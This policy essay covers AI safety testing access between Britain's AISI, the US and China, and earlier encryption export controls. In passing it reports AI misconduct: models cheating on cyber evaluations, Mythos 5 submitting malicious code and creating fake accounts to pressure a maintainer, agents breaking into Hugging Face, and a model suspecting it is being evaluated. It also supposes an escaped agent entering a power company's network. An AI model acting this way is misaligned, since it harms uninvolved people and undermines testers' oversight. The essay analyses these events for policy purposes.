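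In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. This is a reason for some caution about the April scores too, because a model that finds a shortcut to the flag hasn't shown the skill the task is meant to measure.

Even with these doubts, AISI's testing gave Britain information it couldn't have got from Anthropic's announcement, because AISI had put models from several companies through the same tests. AISI used the results to urge British organisations to install updates, restrict access and keep good logs. It also learned that its tests were becoming too easy and began planning simulations that included defenders.

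### An attack during testing

An outside tester can cause the kind of harm it is looking for. In July 2026 AISI discovered that models in its cyber evaluations had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests, though it found no real-world harm. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. Agents using OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions on the open internet, but most of the behaviour came from the Mythos agent, according to Scientific American.

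AISI published an incident report, tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests, and investigated why the model had behaved this way. Anthropic carried out its own analysis. Both learned about a failure that a safer test might have missed, but the incident also gave developers a fair reason to ask how well a foreign institute contains their models, just as governments ask companies about their safety practices.

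### The partnership with the United States

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to models and research, and exchange staff. They published results from joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The American institute is now called CAISI.

The two still work together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. Neither government had an American company's secrets to protect in that test. AISI also tests open-weight models, which requires no permission. It found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

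### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They now call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom is coordinating it in 2026. The members have concentrated on how to measure models, which is easier to agree on than how safe a model has to be.

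Members have run tests together. A joint exercise that AISI described in July 2025 aimed to improve methods for testing whether agents might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Shared software makes such work easier because institutes running the same test can at least start from the same code. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit that lets evaluators write prompts, give a model tools and have another model grade the answers. It later added dozens of ready-made evaluations.

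Institutes that run the same code can still get results that aren't comparable. If one allows a model 10 million tokens and another allows 100 million, they can reach very different scores even when both report honestly. In AISI's tests, models kept advancing through The Last Ones as AISI raised the token limit. AISI's own comparison has this weakness, since it ran some older models only up to 10 million tokens.

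By February 2026 the members had agreed on several principles, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should state their purpose in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report the uncertainty in their results. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. If a safeguard stopped 99 of 100 harmful requests in English but only 90 of 100 in Swahili, for example, ten times as many would get through in Swahili, and a developer that tested only in English wouldn't know. This is a good argument for letting more countries test, since Kenya's institute is better placed to find such a gap than Britain's.

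The network finished its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. It explains how outside evaluators should choose tests, bring out a model's full ability and keep records that make results comparable. But it covers only existing automated tests, such as multiple-choice questions. It excludes tests of agents and attempts to break safeguards, according to the Australian government's summary, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*. The guidance therefore gives institutes no agreed way to run a test like The Last Ones. The members plan to address agents next.

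None of this entitles a member to another member's models or classified findings. CAISI, the American institute, "will continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency it belongs to.

### What the institutes asked for in Seoul

The network met in Seoul in July 2026, shortly after the United States lifted its ban on foreign use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a technical meeting, with demonstrations of tools and discussion of how to evaluate agents. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports the views of Kim Myuhng-joo, head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Kim said that the ban had unsettled the institutes and that delegates wanted earlier access to relevant US government information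 before Washington took similar action again. Kim was also concerned that American and Chinese controls could leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage.

The delegates' request for advance notice was modest, since it wouldn't require anyone to hand over a model. Notice would let an institute finish a test, save its results or warn its government before losing access. It would be hard to give in an emergency like the one the US government believed it faced in June, when it gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply. But there is plenty of time to give notice of a planned change in who tests first, and the US government made such a change within weeks.

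### The autumn dispute

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. Eight days later, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had not given it to Britain's AISI for pre-release testing, though similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that some people in Britain feared only Washington would review frontier models from then on.

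Anthropic gave no reason at the time for withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), the company has not linked the decision to AISI's report on Mythos 5's behaviour in July, though some readers might suspect retaliation. Anthropic's launch announcement suggests another explanation, because it said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

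On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met at the United Nations the same day. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second missed test in a month for Anthropic.

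*Politico* did not say when the White House first made the request. It reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far and gave Mythos 5.1 as the example, so the request probably came before the September launches. Neither company would explain its decision.

A senior administration official gave *Politico* two reasons. The government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and the US went first because the companies were American. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

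The security reason is plausible for a model like Mythos, which few people can use. If the model can find flaws in American systems, the government has an interest in repairing them before more people get access, even friendly ones. The reason is much weaker for a model about to go on general sale, because attackers will be able to use it within weeks anyway and a few British testers add little to the risk.

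America could test models first without keeping Britain out. The June executive order already let developers give the US government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners saw it. AISI would then need time to test between the US review and the release. If the US review took 30 days, a release on day 30 would leave AISI no time to test beforehand, while a release on day 40 would leave it ten days, more than it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two governments could also test at the same time, as they did in 2024.

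On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, describes the change as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the reason for the reversal remains unclear. British diplomacy may have helped, as may the companies' wish to have AISI's testers back.

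AISI regained access and tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model in November. In 96% of cases, this version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in normal use, so a good result from this one is less reassuring. The same work, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. Britain could measure this problem directly because it had the model, whereas the European Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about it.

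### The encryption briefing

Some safety information reaches allies without passing through a testing institute. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

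The day after the American announcement, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026), Whitehouse said Britain had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reported that the prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment that the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive.

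The briefing let the NCSC tell British organisations that there was no immediate threat but that they still had to meet their deadlines for changing encryption. The NCSC kept the deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030.

British and American intelligence agencies have decades of practice in handling each other's secrets, which made the briefing easier than sharing a model with a research institute that publishes its results. But Washington decided what to pass on, and British officials couldn't tell the public enough for outside experts to verify the threat. Kenya and Singapore belong to the testing network, but membership doesn't entitle them to such a briefing.

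### What voluntary access gives, and how easily a country can lose it

Voluntary testing can begin earlier than testing under EU law, which normally cannot start until around a model's release. AISI had access to Mythos 5.2 while Anthropic could still change it or hold it back. Developers also have less to fear from AISI than from a regulator, which probably helps explain why companies let AISI attack their internal monitors.

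Companies cooperate partly out of self-interest. AISI finds jailbreaks and other flaws that a company would rather have a friendly tester discover than a criminal. Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, so a company can't easily replace its work. A smaller institute has less to offer and would probably find it harder to get the same access.

The arrangement is weak because anyone with more influence over the developer can end it. In September the White House simply made a request, without needing a new law or an export licence. The developer had good reason to agree, because the White House had stopped its foreign sales in June. AISI had no deadline to enforce and nobody to appeal to. Britain had a similar but much longer experience after the Second World War, when it lost access to American nuclear information and had to wait more than a decade to recover it.

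A tester that relies on voluntary access may also become reluctant to publish bad news. AISI reported Mythos 5's attempted attack, and soon afterwards it did not get to test the next Mythos model. The timing may be a coincidence, but an institute with less standing could respond by leaving bad findings out of its reports. There is no sign that AISI has done so. On 28 September, in the middle of the dispute, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software projects in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

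A legal right of access would have been harder for Washington to remove, because a company that obeyed the White House might have had to pay a European fine. But it probably wouldn't have secured access to Mythos 5.1, because the AI Act covers models offered in the EU and Anthropic had offered this one only to American organisations. Such laws are less useful for models that aren't sold abroad, which may include the ones that worry governments most.

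Britain could pass a law requiring developers to submit their models for testing before selling them there. AISI would then look more like a regulator, and companies might tell it less. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a developer could find it easier to delay a British launch than to comply. A narrower law could keep the voluntary arrangement and let the government demand a test only if a developer refuses one for a model already on sale in Britain. That law would have covered Opus 5.5 after its launch, but the test would have come too late to affect the release.

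## What the United States and China ask of each other

The EU can make demands of American developers because they sell there, and Britain can test American models as long as Washington doesn't object. China has neither advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so Beijing can't threaten to shut them out of its market, and Washington treats China as the main country to keep from getting advanced AI. The two governments negotiate instead, and so far have agreed on a few sentences about human control and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

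### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first US–China government talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides made no commitments and issued no joint statement.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, published by the American think tank Brookings, traces the agreement to five years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The statement gives neither country a way to check what the other does. It also covers only the decision itself, so a military could still let AI detect an apparent missile launch and recommend a response.

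After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would start discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks. About eighteen weeks passed before Bessent presented a proposal to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The United States wanted each country to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen that issue.

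Xi was in Washington later that week, and the two governments announced in almost the same words that they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", and the Chinese State Council expected it "in November". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still called it AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

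The September announcement committed both countries to create a channel, but they had not settled how to use it. A week later, Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026).

Bessent described a longer agenda in a speech on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest either government has publicly come to offering to share part of its safety protocols with the other. Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, covers the same speech and mentions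 the new dialogue, but not the exchange on testing or the alert channel. China's official summary of the dialogue doesn't list testing either, so Beijing hasn't yet confirmed the exchange that Washington expects.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while in China's account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had already used that phrase in September, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*.

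Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. In a CNBC interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he spoke only of launching a "major military operation". A rule about every military decision would cover a drone choosing one target, while a rule about major operations might not. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how it would work. Until one of them publishes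 a text, the military agreement is best treated as Bessent's description of a conversation.

### How an incident channel would work

The channel is supposed to reduce the risk that one country mistakes an accident for an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but didn't know who was behind it until OpenAI came forward. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes Stella Biderman, who runs the research nonprofit EleutherAI, as saying that people would have considered the same break-in by a Chinese model "an act of cyberwarfare".

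The most detailed design is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Its recommendations, published after the May summit, are provisional. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes a model's gradual decline. Karson and Koh chose "notification" over "reporting" because the channel would be voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, describes incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority, usually because a law or agreement requires it.

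| Question | What the governments had announced by 17 November | What Karson and Koh propose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers a message? | A "serious" incident, with no threshold | A sudden event that needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| What does it contain? | Nothing specified | Technical facts, in a format both sides agree on beforehand |
| Who sends and receives it? | Nobody named | The State Department with CAISI, and China's foreign ministry with its internet regulator |
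| What does it leave out? | Nothing specified | Blame, intelligence, wider disputes about AI rules, and attacks attributed to a state |
| What must the receiver do? | Nothing specified | Nothing; the channel is for communication only |

The middle column follows EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Suppose an American developer's agent escapes from a test and enters the network of a Chinese power company. The developer tells CAISI, whose staff help the State Department write a message giving the time the agent got in, the internet addresses it used, the systems it is known to have touched, whether it is still running and whom to call. The Chinese regulator passes the addresses to the power company, which blocks them and searches its logs. Nobody has to reveal the model's weights, its test scores or how it found the flaw.

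China would still have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had attacked on purpose could also call it an accident. The addresses would confirm where the intrusion came from but not why it happened. The message would be more believable if the sender volunteered addresses that China hadn't found, since a spy agency would be reluctant to reveal its own way in. It would also be more believable if the agent stopped when the sender said it would. Neither would prove the intrusion was accidental, but China could check both before retaliating.

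A government also can't warn another about an incident it doesn't yet know about. Even an instant hotline would barely have shortened Australia's wait to hear about the Medicare breach. Karson and Koh admit that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped, but they want to build the channel anyway because waiting for better systems could take too long.

China and the United States already have a presidential hotline and a defence telephone link. The defence link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is too slow for an AI agent copying itself between servers. The people answering either line may not understand AI. Politics has been the bigger problem. Chinese officials did not answer calls on the hotline after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left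 the defence link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

Karson and Koh would therefore put the channel in civilian agencies and use it regularly for routine messages, so that staff know each other before an emergency. IAPS's companion proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, adds shared definitions and a joint review after each incident. But a civilian channel may be too slow for a military emergency. In a scenario from a hotline proposal that Lawfare published in June 2024, an American autonomous weapon malfunctions in the South China Sea. The Chinese military would need to know within minutes, but the message would first have to pass through the foreign ministry and the internet regulator. The military crisis line that the presidents agreed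 to work on in September would suit that case better.

The channel would also be bilateral. Karson and Koh argue that two parties can coordinate more easily than twenty, and that the United States and China lead in frontier AI. But if an American agent attacked an Indonesian hospital, Indonesia would learn nothing through the channel. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that other countries might follow the precedent (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*).

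### What Beijing wants from American companies

Neither government has described the September agreement as giving either side access to the other's models or test methods. An institute in Beijing would be unlikely to get a restricted model such as Mythos from its developer. OpenAI blocked access from China to its programming interface in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere that are more than half Chinese-owned. The White House would probably object too, since it asked both companies to withhold new models from Britain temporarily.

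Beijing has pressed its demands most openly over chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. A backdoor would let an outsider track a chip or shut it down. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry location tracking, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It told the company to explain the risk and submit supporting documents.

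Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, and the regulator had published no technical evidence of one. But Nvidia couldn't easily settle the matter with documents, because they could omit a backdoor. Chinese engineers would have needed the design files, which are among Nvidia's most valuable secrets, and even those wouldn't prove that the factory had built exactly that design.

Beijing may also have wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Over a year later, Bessent said that Chinese customers had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, because China was building up its own chip industry. The two motives are compatible, because a government that fears a foreign off switch has a security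 reason to prefer domestic suppliers. That fear is easier to understand after June 2026, when Washington cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models in one evening.

China's rules on AI services work mostly by excluding foreign ones. Under the 2023 rules for generative AI, the regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks Chinese law. A 2024 technical document on complying with those rules adds that a company building on someone else's model must use one filed with the authorities. A Chinese app therefore can't simply send its users' questions to an American model. Apple turned to Alibaba for AI features on iPhones sold in China.

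### What China keeps at home

China also restricts what its own developers can send abroad. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, the commerce ministry added several AI techniques to its list of technologies that need an export licence. They included the kind of personalised recommendation that TikTok depends on. A buyer could then acquire the app, but would need Beijing's approval to get its algorithm.

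In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of fear that they would reveal confidential information. This advice makes safety cooperation harder even on topics neither government considers secret, because the people who would have to explain safety tests can't easily meet.

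Yet many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which American developers guard more closely than anything else. Bessent told Axios that Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", and described these models as 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones but without guardrails. He also mentioned an incident in which Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Bessent has an interest in presenting Chinese models as the danger, and his percentages are rough impressions. But if Chinese officials share some of his concern, they have their own reason to want warnings about incidents.

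### What each side can learn without asking

American developers publish more about safety than Chinese developers do. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on novel risks from their products. The review covered only public documents, and Chinese companies may tell their regulators things they don't publish. Since January 2023, for example, China has required providers of deepfake services to report illegal or harmful content promptly to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

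American disclosure also has gaps. The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, updated its comparison in November 2025 with *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, though OpenAI described a system of escalation thresholds and on-call staff for incidents. Some companies promise to warn governments before anything goes wrong. In July 2025 Anthropic's policy was to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than its standard level of protection, but China would get that warning only if the U.S. government passed it on.

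In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body with government backing. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their models. They did not have to name a level of danger at which they would stop. In May 2024, Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, had joined American and European companies in the Seoul commitments, which go further by calling for such thresholds and a published safety framework.

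A national standards committee published China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The new version covers loss of control, the misuse of open models, and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is guidance rather than law, but it shows American officials that Chinese experts worry about many of the same things as Anthropic or the EU. Karson and Koh point out that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

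The same committee's 2024 document on generative AI services is much more exact. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers sampled have to be acceptable. The developer also needs a separate set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them.

Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot says, such as political content, discrimination or violations of someone's rights. A 5% failure rate may be tolerable for these risks, but it would be far too high for instructions on making a nerve agent, since someone who asked twenty such questions would get one answer on average. The document therefore shows outsiders the content-control standards Chinese developers must meet, but little about how they test for catastrophic misuse.

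American testers can partly make up for this by examining Chinese models directly, as CAISI did with Kimi K3. Chinese testers can read a long safety report on Mythos but can't check it because they don't have access to the model. The United States could therefore learn most from Chinese developers' internal tests and incident records, and China from access to the restricted American models.

### Whether the two countries should share safety information

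Supporters of narrow engagement argue that each country benefits when the other's AI is under control. An agent that escapes in Shanghai can damage American systems, and a terrorist can misuse a model whichever country built it. Karson and Koh add that a voluntary channel has few drawbacks. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. American governments have applied similar reasoning to the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

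The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue that treating every AI link with China as a loss can harm American security. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models from other providers, but their safeguards blocked the attack code it had to submit, so it used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 instead. The example shows that a Chinese model can help American defenders, but it is weaker support for exchanging safety information, because Hugging Face could download GLM without an agreement between the governments.

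Theft is the most common American objection. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation and jailbreaks, according to OECD's *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Theft of U.S. AI Models* (2026). A government that believes this will hesitate to explain how American developers detect copying or jailbreaks. But the objection applies much less to an incident channel, because a warning about an escaped agent needn't reveal those detection methods. It applies more to Bessent's exchange on pre-release testing, where a detailed account of how to bring out a model's hidden abilities could also help a rival improve its own models.

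Some Americans also fear that Beijing will demand something in return for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. Karson and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to perceive roughly the same level of risk, so that neither can treat its participation as a favour. Keeping chip controls out of the September talks was consistent with that, and China accepted a channel anyway. China could still stop answering during the next dispute over Taiwan. It would then lose the warnings it receives, but might think that worthwhile at the time.

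Distrust is just as strong in China. Asia Times reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected more American controls whatever happened. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent saw no contradiction, because he considers the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and sees the military agreement as a separate matter. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why Beijing should explain its safety problems to a government that says it intends to stay ahead.

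Some Chinese scholars are more optimistic. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and welcomed the May summit for making the discussion more pragmatic.

The channel can start before either side's suspicions are resolved. The governments could name the offices that will answer, agree on what a first message must contain and send a practice alert about an invented incident. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could announce those three steps without revealing any secrets of either country's AI.

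## Earlier export controls on software

The US government restricted software exports long before it demanded licences for Anthropic's models in June 2026. In the 1990s it limited the encryption American companies could sell abroad, and in 2013 it agreed with 40 other countries to control tools for breaking into computers. Both controls hindered people trying to make computers safer, and governments eventually relaxed them.

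### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. US law classed it as a munition, and until 1983 every export of it needed an individual licence from the State Department. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study for Congress, reports that under the munitions rules officials could take as long as they liked over an application and refuse it on grounds as general as the national interest, and no court could review the decision. For civilian technology with military uses, by contrast, the Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreigners could buy something equivalent elsewhere.

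The Council thought the controls had two main purposes. One was to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption, because that spread would make it harder for American intelligence agencies to read foreign messages. Senior officials accepted that the agencies would eventually lose some of their ability to read these messages anyway. The other purpose was to watch and influence the industry. A company that wanted to export had to explain its product to the government, so officials learned in detail what new products could do. The US government gets similar information today when AI developers let it examine their models before release.

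In 1992 the government agreed to make it easier to export mass-market software whose keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. A computer testing a billion keys a second could try them all in about 18 minutes. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would need more than two years for a 56-bit key. The conditions also limited the public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key to 512 bits. Public keys work differently and have to be much longer to be equally safe.

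The State Department published the technical conditions in a newsletter instead of the Federal Register, so it could change them without consulting the public. Exporters could still read them, whereas most open-source developers can't read the White House's framework for reviewing AI models.

Some users abroad could get strong encryption. The government generally granted licences to banks and to foreign subsidiaries of American companies for their own use, and it had moved products that only checked a user's identity to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. Officials could therefore protect international payments without allowing strong encryption to be exported to everyone.

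Other foreigners could often get strong encryption without permission. The cryptographer Matthew Green recalls in Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) that they could easily get past the checks meant to stop them from downloading the strong-encryption version of the Netscape browser. They could also write their own encryption software. The American company RSA Security hired developers abroad because it could import strong encryption more easily than export it.

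Since the aim was delay, these leaks don't prove that the controls failed. The controls may have given American intelligence several more years of readable messages, but outsiders can't measure that gain. The costs to business were easier to see. According to a Tech Monitor report at the time, the Council wanted 56-bit products to be easy to export, with a limit that rose as technology improved, and warned that strict controls could help foreign competitors.

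### The Bernstein case

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to show that the export rules made no sense. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which convert data into a short fingerprint that is hard to reverse. Snuffle could use a freely available hash function to encrypt data, and its source code filled fewer than four printed pages.

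Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program, a paper about it and a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. After he sued, the department decided that he could publish the paper without a licence but still needed one for the code and the instructions. Later Commerce Department rules let people export encryption code without a licence if it was printed on paper, but not if it was on a floppy disk.

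In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The government had argued that it was controlling what the code did, not the ideas in it. The majority answered that programmers also write source code for other people to read, so the Constitution protects it as speech even though a computer can run it. The majority objected most to the licensing procedure, which let officials refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide, but there was no time limit if they referred the application to the president, and applicants couldn't appeal to a court.

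The majority found that the rules had discouraged scientists from publishing. Peter Junger, a law professor, had told the court in a statement that he censored his own work for fear of breaking them. The judges accepted that a government can sometimes block a publication that would directly and immediately endanger national security, but the government hadn't argued that publishing Snuffle would do so.

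The ruling never became settled precedent. The government asked for a rehearing, and the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could reconsider the case. The Commerce Department changed its rules before the rehearing took place. In April 2000, however, another appeals court agreed in Junger's lawsuit that the Constitution protects source code as speech.

### How the encryption controls ended

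The government gave up most of the controls in stages. In December 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's list. Bernstein still needed a licence, but from a different agency. The bigger change came in January 2000, when the bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to businesses and private individuals abroad. That October the bureau extended the same treatment to government customers in the EU and eight other countries, and dropped a 30-day waiting period for those destinations.

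Litigation, foreign competition and complaints from industry all pushed the government in this direction, and the timing doesn't show which mattered most.

### The weak versions return

Companies could stop making weak encryption after 2000, but many web servers still supported it. Netscape had designed its system for secure connections, SSL, so that a browser and a server would first select the best encryption both could use. An American server could use strong encryption with American browsers and weak encryption with foreign ones. SSL's successor, TLS, kept this arrangement.

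In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack they called FREAK, which used this leftover option against people who had strong encryption. According to Cryptography Engineering, it works in four steps:

1. A browser asks a server for strong encryption. An attacker who controls the connection between them changes the message into a request for the export version.
2. The server sends a 512-bit export key.
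3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key even though it never asked for one.
4. The attacker finds the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make the key, and can then read and alter everything that passes between browser and server.

The fourth step took about seven and a half hours and cost $104 in rented computing power. Many servers created one export key at startup and used it until they restarted, so the attacker could do the calculation once and then attack many visitors.

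About 37% of 14 million websites still supported the export keys, including the sites of the White House and the NSA, the agency that had most wanted to keep exported encryption weak. An attack worked only if the visitor's browser also had the bug, as Apple's Safari and the Android browser did.

The Logjam attack, disclosed later that year, exploited a flaw in TLS itself, so it didn't need a bug in the browser. It worked against Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a secret key, which relies on a large prime number that both sides know. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, report that after a week of calculations for one 512-bit prime, they could break a connection that used it in about 70 seconds. Of the million most popular websites, 539,000 offered encrypted connections, and 8.4% of those accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman. Nearly all of these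 used one of two primes, so two weeks of calculations were enough to attack almost every one.

The researchers were demonstrating attacks, so they measured how many sites were exposed, not how many people were harmed. But exposure alone defeated the idea behind the controls, because the government had wanted encryption that only the NSA could break, and within two decades academics could break it with rented computers. Americans were at risk too, because their own servers still offered the weak encryption meant for foreigners.

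### The control on intrusion software

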